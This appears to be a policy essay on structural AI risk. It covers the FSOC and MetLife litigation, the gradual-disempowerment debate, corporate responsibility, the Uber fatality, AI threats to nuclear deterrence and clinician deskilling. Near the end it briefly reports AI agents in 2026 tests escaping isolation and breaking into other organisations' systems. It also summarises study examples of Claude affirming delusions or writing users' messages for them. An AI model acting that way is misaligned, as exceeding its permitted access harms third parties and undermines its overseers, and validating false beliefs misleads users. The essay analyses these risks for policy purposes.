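American regulators have longer experience with such a broad category. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior regulators. The Council can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if serious financial trouble at the company "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States".

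In 2012 the Council published guidance on what this phrase meant. A threat would exist if financial markets or lending could be impaired badly enough to significantly damage the wider economy. The guidance described how a company's trouble might spread. For example, other firms might lose money they had lent it, or it might have to sell assets so quickly that prices fell across the market. The Council also named indicators, such as total assets, total debt and reliance on short-term borrowing.

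In December 2014, after 12 meetings with MetLife and more than 21,000 pages of submissions, the Council voted 9–1 to designate the insurer. MetLife sued, and Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded the decision in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016).

Collyer had two main reasons. The first was that the Council had departed from its own guidance without admitting it. It had promised to consider how vulnerable a company was to financial trouble, but did not do so for MetLife. It had also said that a threat meant significant damage to the economy. According to Lincoln Daily News' *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'*, Collyer wrote that the Council had asserted such damage "but never explained how it would result". Her second reason was that the Council had counted the benefits of supervision but refused to consider the cost to MetLife. The Council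 claimed those benefits before the Federal Reserve had decided which special rules would apply to insurers like MetLife.

Collyer accepted that the phrase in the statute was "open to numerous interpretations", but she objected that the Council had chosen one and then ignored it. She did not rule that systemic risk was too vague a concept for the law, or that MetLife was safe. The case is therefore a poor precedent for the view that regulators should avoid broad categories altogether. It is useful as a warning to an AI regulator that might announce a definition of structural risk, find that a company falls outside it, and act against the company anyway. European courts apply different legal tests, but companies anywhere can reasonably complain if officials change a standard without saying so.

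The Council appealed, then settled the case in January 2018, according to Wikipedia's article *MetLife Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. In 2019 it adopted guidance that it would first address risky *activities* across the financial system and designate a single company only if that failed. It would also weigh costs against benefits and estimate how likely the company was to fall into financial distress. New guidance in 2023 dropped that estimate. In March 2026 the Council proposed returning to most of the 2019 approach (Federal Register, 2026). Weighing costs and considering the likelihood of distress are consistent with Collyer's ruling, according to a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), a Columbia Law School site. The Council was still finalizing the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

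Looking first at activities makes sense for structural risks. If many insurers own similar assets and would all sell them in a panic, closer supervision of one insurer may do little to prevent a crash. A rule about how every insurer may hold those assets could do much more. This is the same comparison as in the single-actor test. The Council's plan also helps with deciding who should act. In some cases, the Council would ask the relevant regulator to explain in writing, by a deadline, how it proposed to deal with the risk. An AI regulator could copy this procedure. If it found that AI was leaving fewer people able to do essential work unaided, it might have no power over how workers are trained, but it could ask the education ministry for a plan.

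Other parts of the proposal show how much a broad category leaves to interpretation. The Council would stop considering "destabilizing activities", a term from 2023, because it found the term unclear and the reasoning behind it circular. It would also require a threat of "severe" damage to the economy, a higher threshold than in 2023. Each set of guidance since 2012 has come from a different administration than the previous set, while the phrase in the statute has stayed the same.

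The Council would consider whether financial regulation itself burdens economic growth and so endangers financial stability. The Council argues that growth is the best foundation for stability, which may be true. But Congress gave it the power to put risky companies under stricter supervision, and it could use the same concept of financial stability to argue for less supervision. Anyone who wants a law against "structural risk" should expect later officials to interpret it in ways its supporters would dislike.

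### Ngo's prediction of misuse

Supporters of a broad idea can lose control of how it is used, even if no law adopts it. In early 2026 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, predicted that people would misuse the term "gradual disempowerment". He compared it to the ideas of alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which he considers valuable but thinks gave people at AI companies an excuse to do "safety" work that was never meant to succeed with much more powerful systems. Ngo planned to avoid the term and describe his own research with headings such as "understanding power".

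Jan Kulveit accepted that there was some risk of this but said it mostly did not match his experience so far. He also thought Ngo's alternative, "understanding power", confused a field of study with a process that might happen, which is what "gradual disempowerment" names. In his view, someone who refuses to name the process will have to either invent another name or stop thinking about it. Kulveit added that he and his co-authors had deliberately used a broader, more neutral label, "post-AGI civilizational equilibria", for their events and research, although the name of their paper would have been a more convenient brand.

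Kulveit also doubted that the idea was a good excuse for working at an AI company. He thought three groups would rather not discuss it. Some people expect AI to kill everyone soon and consider the idea a distraction from that danger. Some trust a particular company and think the idea distracts from helping that company win. Others would prefer AI safety to be a tidy technical problem that doesn't involve the distribution of power.

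Ngo answered that he didn't expect much misuse yet, because the people now discussing the idea were mostly sincere and already took the danger of an AI takeover seriously. He was more concerned about people who find talk of takeover embarrassing and would welcome a milder-sounding danger. As an example of how ideas change when they spread, he mentioned a Vox article with a headline saying that an AI disaster would be creepier than *The Terminator*. Ngo thought that Christiano had played down robot armies in his scenario, and that Vox had then misread him and played them down further. Ngo also said that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had used the claim that slow AI progress is safer than a sudden leap to justify racing towards advanced AI.

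They disagreed less by the end. Ngo conceded that avoiding the term completely would go too far. He would use it for the specific process but not as a banner for a group of people, and he suggested building a research field around "empowering humans", which could address both gradual disempowerment and sudden takeover. Kulveit's experience is weak evidence against Ngo's prediction, which is about what will happen once the idea becomes popular. But Ngo gave no date and did not say how much misuse would prove him right, so his prediction is hard to falsify, the same fault that critics find in claims about disempowerment.

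Other participants feared a different kind of misuse. Because disempowerment would be gradual, people who discuss it talk a lot about fairly small, current harms. Campaigners who care mainly about those harms could adopt the phrase "gradual disempowerment" and draw money and attention away from the long-term danger. One participant imagined a worse outcome, in which one political party opposed gradual disempowerment and the other supported it in response, or at least refused to act against it.

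This worry is reasonable, but campaigns about present harms can also help reduce long-term risk. A union that won the right to challenge an AI system's decisions would serve its current members and also preserve a way for people to correct such systems later. It is a mistake, however, to treat every present harm as evidence for the long-term theory. A law against deepfakes could be excellent and still do nothing to keep governments dependent on their citizens.

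Precise language reduces this problem but can't prevent it. One suggestion was to replace "gradual disempowerment" with "inexorable disempowerment", because "gradual" sounds mild. That would change the tone, but a minister still wouldn't know which decisions to make. A campaign for a specific measure, such as a minimum testing period, would be harder to take over because people could see whether the campaign had succeeded.

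### Narrow measures without a complete plan

Governments have already turned a broad diagnosis into narrow rules, which is the best answer to the charge that the category is too broad to guide policy. By the 1980s, scientists had good reason to think that industrial chemicals were damaging the ozone layer. No country could solve this alone, and one that gave up the chemicals might lose business to others. Governments nevertheless agreed on rules in the 1987 Montreal Protocol.

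The protocol meets all four requirements. It lists particular chemicals in groups and limits how much of each group countries may produce and consume. Governments report the amounts every year. Each government is responsible for its own industry, and a committee examines possible violations. Countries phase out the chemicals, restrict trade in them with non-members, and pay into a fund that helps poorer members switch. Negotiators did not need a general theory of how industry harms the environment to agree on any of this.

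Kulveit and colleagues offer some proposals for slowing or averting gradual disempowerment, but write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

A plan is harder to find here because companies that replace their staff with AI want to produce goods without needing people, and according to the theory that is the source of the danger. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food, and most did not care which chemical kept it cold, so once manufacturers had substitutes, people could keep the benefit and remove most of the harm. A substitute for replacing staff with AI would have to let companies produce goods cheaply while keeping institutions dependent on people, or protect people in another way once that dependence had gone.

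Some smaller measures can be useful even without a complete plan. Governments introduced seat belts without a complete plan for ending traffic deaths. But seat belts protect a driver whether or not other drivers wear them, while a country that limits AI on its own may lose industry to its neighbours. Some partial measures could also make matters worse, such as replacing lost wages with a payment that the government could withdraw at any time.

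A regulator also has to justify the cost of its measures. The Council's proposed guidance requires an estimate of how likely a company is to fail. Under the same rule, an AI regulator would have to estimate how likely disempowerment is and how much a measure would reduce that likelihood. There are no reliable figures for either. Tom Davidson would leave most of this work until later, which avoids paying for measures that turn out to be unnecessary.

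Policymakers can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing measures that are worth having even if the theory is wrong. For example, a government could require every agency that uses AI to decide on taxes or benefits to record those decisions in a register and name an official who can reverse them. The threshold would be any decision that changes what a person pays or receives, the register would be the indicator, and a national audit office could order an agency to reconsider its mistakes. This would protect citizens from ordinary errors whatever happened in the long run. But if officials approved whatever the system proposed, the register would show human control that did not exist, so the audit office would also have to check how often officials overruled the system and whether they had the time and knowledge to do so.

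## Whether structural explanations excuse developers

Critics fear that talk of structural risk makes it harder to know whom to hold responsible. A company that builds something dangerous can say that competition left it no choice, and if every company can say the same, perhaps nobody did anything wrong. By contrast, when an agency has to name an official who can reverse an AI system's decisions, people know whom to hold responsible for a bad one.

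### Krueger and Shah on "accident" and "structural"

In January 2023 David Krueger published *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* because he thought the usual vocabulary already excused developers. He expected companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stopped them, and thought calling the result an "accident" would absolve the people responsible. He wrote that they should have known better, and that some of them almost certainly did. He also thought "misuse" was wrong, because hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves.

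Rohin Shah answered that when a company deploys a product, the word "accident" often invites blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. "Structural" sounded to him much more like an excuse, because it suggests that the structure was at fault and no specific person or organisation was.

Krueger conceded that this was "a good point" and that it gave people a rhetorical reason to avoid the structural framing, but he still thought that framing often described reality better. He argued that people who hear only about careless developers will think developers just need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives to be less careful.

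Others disagreed about what "accident" implies. Olivier Coutu pointed out that people in road safety are giving up the word because it suggests nobody is at fault. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, replied that President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its name and still assigned a lot of blame. Rob Bensinger doubted that "recklessness" would be an improvement, because a researcher who doesn't feel reckless at work would assume the warning was about somebody else.

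Researchers could test how these words affect readers by describing the same disaster to one group as an accident and to another as a structural failure, then asking both whom they blame. Neither Krueger nor Shah had such evidence. But the choice of word matters less than how people use the explanation. A company can say "our competitors forced us" without using the word "structural", and a regulator can study competition and still fine the company.

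### Between intent and accident

A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* recommended a legal scale with three levels between deliberate harm and pure accident. Suppose a company releases a medical chatbot and patients die after following its advice.

| Level | State of mind | The company's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm | It wanted the patients to die |
| Oblique intent | Knew the harm would follow as a side effect | It knew that patients would die, and released the chatbot for the profit |
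| Recklessness | Knew that there was a chance of harm | Its testers had reported dangerous advice, and it went ahead anyway |
| Negligence | Should have known that there was a chance of harm | It never checked the medical advice |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | It tested thoroughly, and a fault appeared that nobody could have foreseen |

Krueger argued that "a known side-effect is not an accident." He objected that the terms "accident" and "misuse" leave out the middle of this scale, where he expects most disasters to fall.

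Competition may explain why a company skipped its tests, but it doesn't make the company less culpable. The excuse can even count against the company, because managers who say they shortened the tests to keep up with a rival's imminent launch admit they knew the tests were short, which is closer to recklessness than to negligence.

The law treats pressure as a separate question and rarely accepts it as an excuse. In England, duress is a defence only if someone has threatened death or serious injury, and it is never a defence to murder. The threat of losing customers does not qualify, and a restaurant can't defend serving spoiled meat by pointing out that its competitors have lower prices. Moral judgement can be more flexible, and most people would blame an engineer less for staying silent if speaking up would have meant losing the job that supported her family.

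### Explanation, blame and duty

Suppose a junior doctor misreads a label near the end of a 30-hour shift and gives a patient a fatal dose. The long shift helps explain the mistake, since many tired doctors would have made it. The doctor may deserve little blame, while a manager who ignored warnings about the shifts deserves a lot. The duty to shorten the shifts might fall on a new health minister who had nothing to do with the death.

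Why something happened, who deserves blame for it and who should now act are therefore separate questions. Someone who uses competition as an excuse treats the answer to the first as though it settled the second:

- Competition explains why AI companies take dangerous risks.
- If competition explains what a company did, the company could not have done otherwise.
- Nobody deserves blame for what they could not have avoided.
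- Therefore AI companies do not deserve blame for taking dangerous risks.

The second premise is false. Poverty helps explain theft, yet most poor people don't steal. A structural explanation usually shows that a pressure makes some behaviour more common, but it doesn't show how hard that pressure was for a particular company to resist.

Holding developers responsible can also change the structure they work in. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list legal liability among the ways a country can change everyone's incentives. If courts make every carmaker pay for the deaths its software causes, each has less to gain from skipping tests. A court that excused a carmaker because its competitors were just as careless would remove this incentive to test and make the structural problem worse.

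However, people who fear punishment may hide their mistakes, and then nobody can learn from them. For this reason, the United States investigates the causes of transport accidents separately from guilt. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, does not assign fault, and the law forbids anyone to use its reports as evidence in a civil action for damages.

### When many people contribute

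Blaming a large organisation is difficult because each person in it does only part of the work. One engineer may know that a car's sensor is unreliable and another that the car will soon be driving at night, without anyone knowing both. Thompson (1980), a political scientist, called this the *problem of many hands*. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible.

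People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or everyone collectively. Thompson argued that both responses distort the idea of responsibility. The head of a department may never have heard of the decision, and collective blame treats an official who objected to it the same as one who pushed it through.

Thompson preferred to judge people individually, by whether they helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely. Officials can make excuses on either ground. One may say that somebody else would have signed the order anyway, and another that she didn't know what the order was for or had no choice. Such excuses only sometimes reduce responsibility, so one has to examine each of them.

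AI companies that cite their competitors are arguing that their own choice makes no difference, because if they don't build the technology, someone else will. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known reply to this kind of excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to feel, but together they cause agony. Parfit thought that each torturer acts wrongly, because an act can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no perceptible difference by itself.

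In another of his examples, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that excused them, neither would have done wrong, even though the man would have lived if neither had fired. The same reasoning applies to two companies that each release a dangerous system because the other is about to.

Some AI companies argue that they are more careful than whoever would replace them, which is a better argument than Parfit's torturers have. A torturer might similarly take the job to press the button less often than the next candidate would. Parfit's examples don't refute this argument, because such a person would reduce the pain. But the company has to establish that it is more careful and that its presence doesn't make other companies hurry.

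Parfit also warned against ignoring small chances of great harm. In the earlier example of 20 reckless companies, reforming one of them lowered the chance of disaster by only about 0.3 percentage points. If the disaster would kill a million people, that reduction would still save about 2,900 lives on average. A company that calls its own contribution negligible may only be comparing it with what all the others contribute.

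### Young's forward-looking responsibility

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought blame was the wrong response to many structural problems. In *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, she described Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because its owner is redeveloping the building. Sandy can't find anything affordable near her job, and when she finally finds a flat, she can't pay the deposit. She faces homelessness although nobody has broken the law or treated her badly.

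Young concluded that people who take part in the housing market share a responsibility to change it, but are not guilty of what happened to Sandy. This responsibility concerns the future, and people have to meet it together, for instance by campaigning for different housing laws. People who have more power or benefit more from the present arrangements should usually do more. Young reserved ordinary blame for people who commit specific wrongs, such as a landlord who breaks the law.

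By this standard, leading AI developers would have a heavy responsibility, because they know more about the technology than most governments do, they profit from it, and officials listen to them. Competition would be the reason for their duty to help change the rules they compete under, and would not reduce that duty.

Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to the book that this excuses people too easily. Suppose a company has a duty in January to work for a common safety rule, and by December it has done nothing. If responsibility concerns only the future, we can tell the company every year to do better the next year, but we can never blame it for the years it wasted. Nussbaum argued that someone who neglects such a duty becomes guilty of neglecting it.

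Nussbaum is right, and Young could accept the point without giving up much. Young feared that blame makes people defensive and divides those who need to cooperate. That may be a reason to be careful about accusing people, but it doesn't show that they are innocent. Nussbaum's objection implies that an AI company's promise to seek coordination should include dates and specific actions, so that others can check whether the company kept it.

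### The fatal Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Clarke and Whittlestone's post wrongly says that a passenger died. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

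| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switched between "vehicle" and "other", and discarded her earlier positions at each change |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, but did not expect her to enter the car's path |
| 1.5 | The software classified her as "other" again, and planned to steer around her |
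| 1.2 | The software recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alarm sounded, and the software planned to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The human operator took the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. Yet its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and it trained its operators to watch for pedestrians who did.

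Uber had limited the car's braking in several ways, which writers often reduce to the claim that engineers had disabled the emergency brake. Its software waited a second before braking hard, in case the emergency was a false alarm. After that, it braked hard only if this could prevent the crash, not to make the impact less severe. Uber also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The companies said that their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

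These details complicate Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, in which the car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Uber's software detected Herzberg in time but did not recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding her required harder braking than the software was designed to allow, so removing the one-second delay alone would not have been enough. Volvo's system might well have saved her. In Volvo's simulations, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but when a British research centre tested the same model on a closed course, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot.

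Zwetsloot and Dafoe blame career and market pressures for the braking decision. Business Insider reported, citing employees and documents, that Uber's self-driving unit turned off emergency braking partly to impress the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, with a ride planned for around April. The reasons Uber gave the NTSB were technical. Both accounts could be true, because a car that brakes hard for no reason is dangerous and makes a poor impression on a passenger. But there is stronger evidence that the engineers felt this pressure than that it determined the decision.

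The NTSB found more serious failings in how Uber organised its tests. The self-driving unit had over 1,000 staff but no safety division and no formal safety plan. In late 2017 it reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Its software relied on that one person in an emergency. A camera recorded the operator, but managers rarely watched the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

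The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent about a third of the drive looking down, and looked up only a second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and concluded that she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe if she had been watching the road. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, which it attributed to an "inadequate safety culture", Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

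Thompson's criteria help to sort out these many hands:

| | How it contributed | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | Watched a show instead of the road | Uber banned phone use while driving | Watched the road |
| Uber's self-driving unit | Limited the braking, removed the second operator and rarely checked the recordings | Pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks, and some operators used their phones | Kept the second operator and checked the recordings |
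| Arizona | Let companies test without submitting a safety plan | The cars were experimental | Examined a plan before allowing tests |

Uber knew about both of the dangers that combined that evening, so its conduct was at least negligent. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) describes a leaked email that warned top managers about frequent accidents involving the cars. If they understood the warning and carried on, "reckless" may be a better description. But the number of accidents alone proves little. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's.

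Uber's conduct after the crash is the best evidence that it had a choice. It changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking could stay on, put a second person back in each car and removed the one-second delay. Nine months after the crash it was testing again, although only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 miles per hour. Competition had therefore not made these precautions impossible. But Uber took them only after a death, a suspension by Arizona's governor and a federal investigation had changed its incentives, as one would expect if the structural explanation were right. Competitive pressure can thus explain Uber's choices without excusing them.

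The criminal case went differently. Prosecutors in the county where Herzberg died passed it to another county because of a potential conflict of interest. In March 2019 the second county's attorney found no basis for holding the company criminally liable, according to WAMC's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car* (2019). The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that she returned the case so that the original prosecutors could decide about other charges. They charged the operator with negligent homicide. Billeaud and Snow (2023) report in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* that the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Under Arizona law, endangerment requires recklessness, which is more blameworthy than negligence, but it doesn't require a death.

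The person with the least control over how Uber ran its tests was therefore the one who went to court. The prosecutors may still have been right about the company, since a poor safety culture is not in itself a crime. But the case is a problem for the view that structural explanations protect developers, because investigators found Uber's part in it by asking why the operator was alone and why nobody had noticed what operators were doing. Someone who looked only at the last step would have seen an operator with a phone.

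Uber accepted some blame. Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* reports that Khosrowshahi used those words several times when employees asked him about the self-driving unit. This probably wouldn't have satisfied Thompson, because an admission that "we" made mistakes doesn't identify who made which decision.

The dispute about the word "accident" also came up here. The NTSB published its findings as an "Accident Report", but its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, added a statement that the crash "was not an accident" because it was predictable and avoidable. He and his colleagues still agreed on the findings about Uber.

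### Competition as a reason not to pause

AI companies made the argument from competition explicitly in 2026. In February, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its AI systems become more dangerous. The revised policy made pausing depend on the company's lead over its competitors, so if a rival is close behind, Anthropic can continue where it had previously promised to stop.

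The case for this change is that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. The single-actor test examines whether the rival would continue at the same speed, and published models give conflicting results. Another weakness is that any company can claim its rivals are less careful. If five companies all keep racing because each believes it is the most careful, at least four of them are wrong.

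A promise to pause is also most useful when a rival is close, because that is when a company is most tempted to cut corners, and the revised policy drops the promise in that situation. In Anthropic's defence, a promise that it would have broken under pressure was never worth much, and a government that knows a company won't pause alone has a better reason to legislate. But a company that gives up a precaution because of its competitors should do more to change the conditions they compete under.

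*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published in July, and an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in September both argued that if competition prevents any company from safely slowing down alone, companies and governments should arrange for all companies to slow down together. The same premise could excuse a company for carrying on, but the letter and the essay used it to call for rules that would bind the company too.

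This is roughly what Young would ask of powerful participants in a harmful structure. But signing a letter requires little sacrifice, and a leading company might welcome an agreement that keeps its rivals behind. Nussbaum's objection is a reason to judge the companies by what they do afterwards, such as whether they support a particular limit when a legislature considers it, whether they accept inspections, and whether their lobbyists ask for the same things as their chief executives.

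The excuse also applies to only some precautions. Stopping all development might achieve little if rivals continued, and could ruin the company. But a company can let outside experts examine a model, report incidents promptly and protect employees who raise concerns with far less harm to itself, and each of these helps even if no other company does it. A company can't justify neglecting them by pointing out that a pause would require coordination.

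### Failures that a developer could have prevented alone

Several times in 2026, AI agents that developers were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. Companies had misconfigured some of the tests, and agents that should have been isolated reached real systems.

Competition may have contributed, since a company in a hurry has less time to check its test setup. But no company needed its rivals' agreement to isolate its own agents, and doing so would have prevented the break-in whatever other developers did. Such intrusions are therefore not very structural at the level of the company, and the ordinary questions about blame apply. Investigators can ask who designed the test, who checked that it was isolated, who was watching the agents, and how long the company took to notice and tell the victims.

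A developer might reply that nobody could have expected its agents to behave as they did, but failing to check their isolation is still closer to negligence than to pure accident, which is at the bottom of the legal scale. Developers isolate agents during tests because they know that agents may do something unexpected.

Each incident also changes what a company should have known. Once developers had disclosed the first intrusions, every other developer had a reason to inspect its own tests. A company that read those disclosures, checked nothing and then let its agents escape in the same way would have been reckless, because it knew about the danger and accepted it.

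## Applying the tests to three cases

Claims about structural risk can fail in several different ways, so it helps to ask the same questions about each of them. This reference has put together the following five:

1. Is there a stated mechanism in which AI is a necessary part?
2. Does the risk survive the reform of any one actor?
3. Has anyone measured the change against a baseline?
4. Which observation, by when, would count against the claim?
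5. Does the process weaken the means of correcting it, and who could still act?

A claim that lacks a mechanism, a baseline or a possible refutation is weak. The questions about reform and correction are different because they help describe the danger, and a danger that one company could end by itself is still real.

### AI that finds hidden nuclear weapons

A nuclear state deters attack partly by hiding some of its weapons, so that it could retaliate even after an enemy had struck first. Strategists call this a *second-strike capability*. Submarines carry missiles under the ocean, and some countries also move missiles around on large vehicles. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used AI's threat to these weapons as an example of structural risk in 2019, although they were unsure how plausible it was. The mechanism has five steps:

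1. Satellites, underwater microphones and other sensors collect more data than human analysts can examine.
2. AI combines the data and picks out submarines or missile vehicles.
3. One state becomes able to destroy nearly all of a rival's weapons at once, or the rival believes that it can.
4. In a crisis, the rival fears losing its weapons and has a reason to put them on high alert or fire them first.
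5. The other state sees these preparations and has a reason to strike before the rival does.

*AI and ISR*, a forum post by a self-described non-specialist, adds that the ability to track a rival's weapons could change every later crisis, even if the state with this ability never meant to use it.

Destroying all of a rival's weapons would be extremely difficult. According to *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a June 2026 article in AI Frontiers, the attacker would have to stop the rival from launching as soon as its sensors detected the attack, and at the same time find every submarine and destroy them all within minutes. Against Russia or China, it would also have to destroy mobile launchers, which the United States, Britain and France do not have.

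As an invented example, suppose a rival has eight submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 43 per cent chance of finding all eight. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding them all, it would need a 98.7 per cent chance of finding each. A single surviving submarine could still destroy many cities. But the chances might not be independent, because a new method that reliably found one submarine might find the others too.

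Published assessments disagree about how close anyone is to this. Sandboxx's *New advances in submarine detection could upend nuclear deterrence* describes AI as the centre of a revolution that is ending the submarines' ability to hide. In the most detailed sceptical assessment, *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, sensors in space, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that detection would improve only if AI were used to process signals from passive sonar, which listens for a submarine without sending out sound. He judged this improvement to be evolutionary and thought it "highly unlikely" that a threat to missile submarines would appear in the coming decades.

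Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani were also sceptical when they spoke to Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. They said an attacker could also undermine a second strike by disabling the networks that carry orders to nuclear forces or by building much better missile defences. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview, reports that AI could plausibly help to track submarines and to recognise mobile missiles in satellite images. But the ocean is vast and noisy, and the other side can take countermeasures. Countermeasures can also target the AI itself. In an experiment mentioned in *AI and ISR*, researchers got image-recognition software to mistake a banana for a toaster.

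This claim does well on the mechanism test. AI is a necessary part of the mechanism, because the data are of little use if nobody can process them in time.

The result of the single-actor test is less clear. If only one state could track its rival's submarines, the danger should disappear once it stopped. But the rival acts on what it fears and cannot inspect secret software to confirm that the tracking has stopped, so restraint by one state would achieve little unless that state could prove it. An agreement between both might achieve more. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences partly to protect each side's ability to retaliate, and each side could check the other's launch sites by satellite. States could not check limits on software in this way, but they could agree to keep submarine-hunting ships out of certain waters.

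During the Cold War, the United States tracked Soviet submarines with microphones on the seabed, which provides a baseline for judging how much AI adds to what navies could already do. Sanchez's work helps with this comparison because he looked at each technology separately.

Many observations could count against the claim, but most of the relevant information is secret. Government purchases are one public source of evidence. The United States and Britain are building new missile submarines that they expect to use for decades, which suggests that neither expects AI to reveal where the submarines are. Governments can be wrong, as they were when they kept building battleships that aircraft could sink. A reasonable test would be whether, by 2036, any nuclear state has changed its patrols, enlarged its arsenal or put its weapons on higher alert because it feared AI-assisted tracking. If none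 had, the claim would be considerably weaker.

Elections and courts would work as before until a war began, but leaders in a crisis might have only minutes to correct a mistake. Both governments can act long before a crisis. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* considers countermeasures including larger arsenals, treaties and attacks on the rival's AI, for example on its data centres. Some of these preventive measures could themselves start a war.

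If Sanchez is right, the claim is well specified but probably false for submarines in the next few decades. His study does not cover mobile missiles, so the question is more open for them. His finding is also about what navies can actually detect, but fear of detection is enough to trigger the mechanism. A government that believed alarming articles about transparent oceans could put its weapons on high alert even though its submarines were safe.

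### Doctors who get used to AI help

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Trials have consistently found that doctors detect more growths with this help, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, but nobody yet knows whether fewer patients die of cancer as a result. Some researchers worry that doctors who get used to the software will find fewer growths without it.

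The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of this in only one study, which Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a common growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648).

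The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But Budzyń and colleagues did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients in the later months may have had fewer growths, or something else may have changed at the centres.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies. The table gives the share in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

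| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss or gain of skill in either group afterwards. Among the experienced doctors, three did better in the last phase than in the first and three did worse.

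These results do not necessarily contradict the Polish ones. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations during the same weeks, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software. The Norwegian study may also have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For this group, the last phase came on average about 17 months after the first, and the extra practice could have hidden a loss.

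### Judgement in conversations with Claude

People can also rely on AI for personal decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. Their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

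Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, or their moral judgements or actions do not reflect their own values. A transcript rarely shows someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government was stalking them, declare a user's partner abusive, or write every message a user sent to someone they were dating.

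One AI model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

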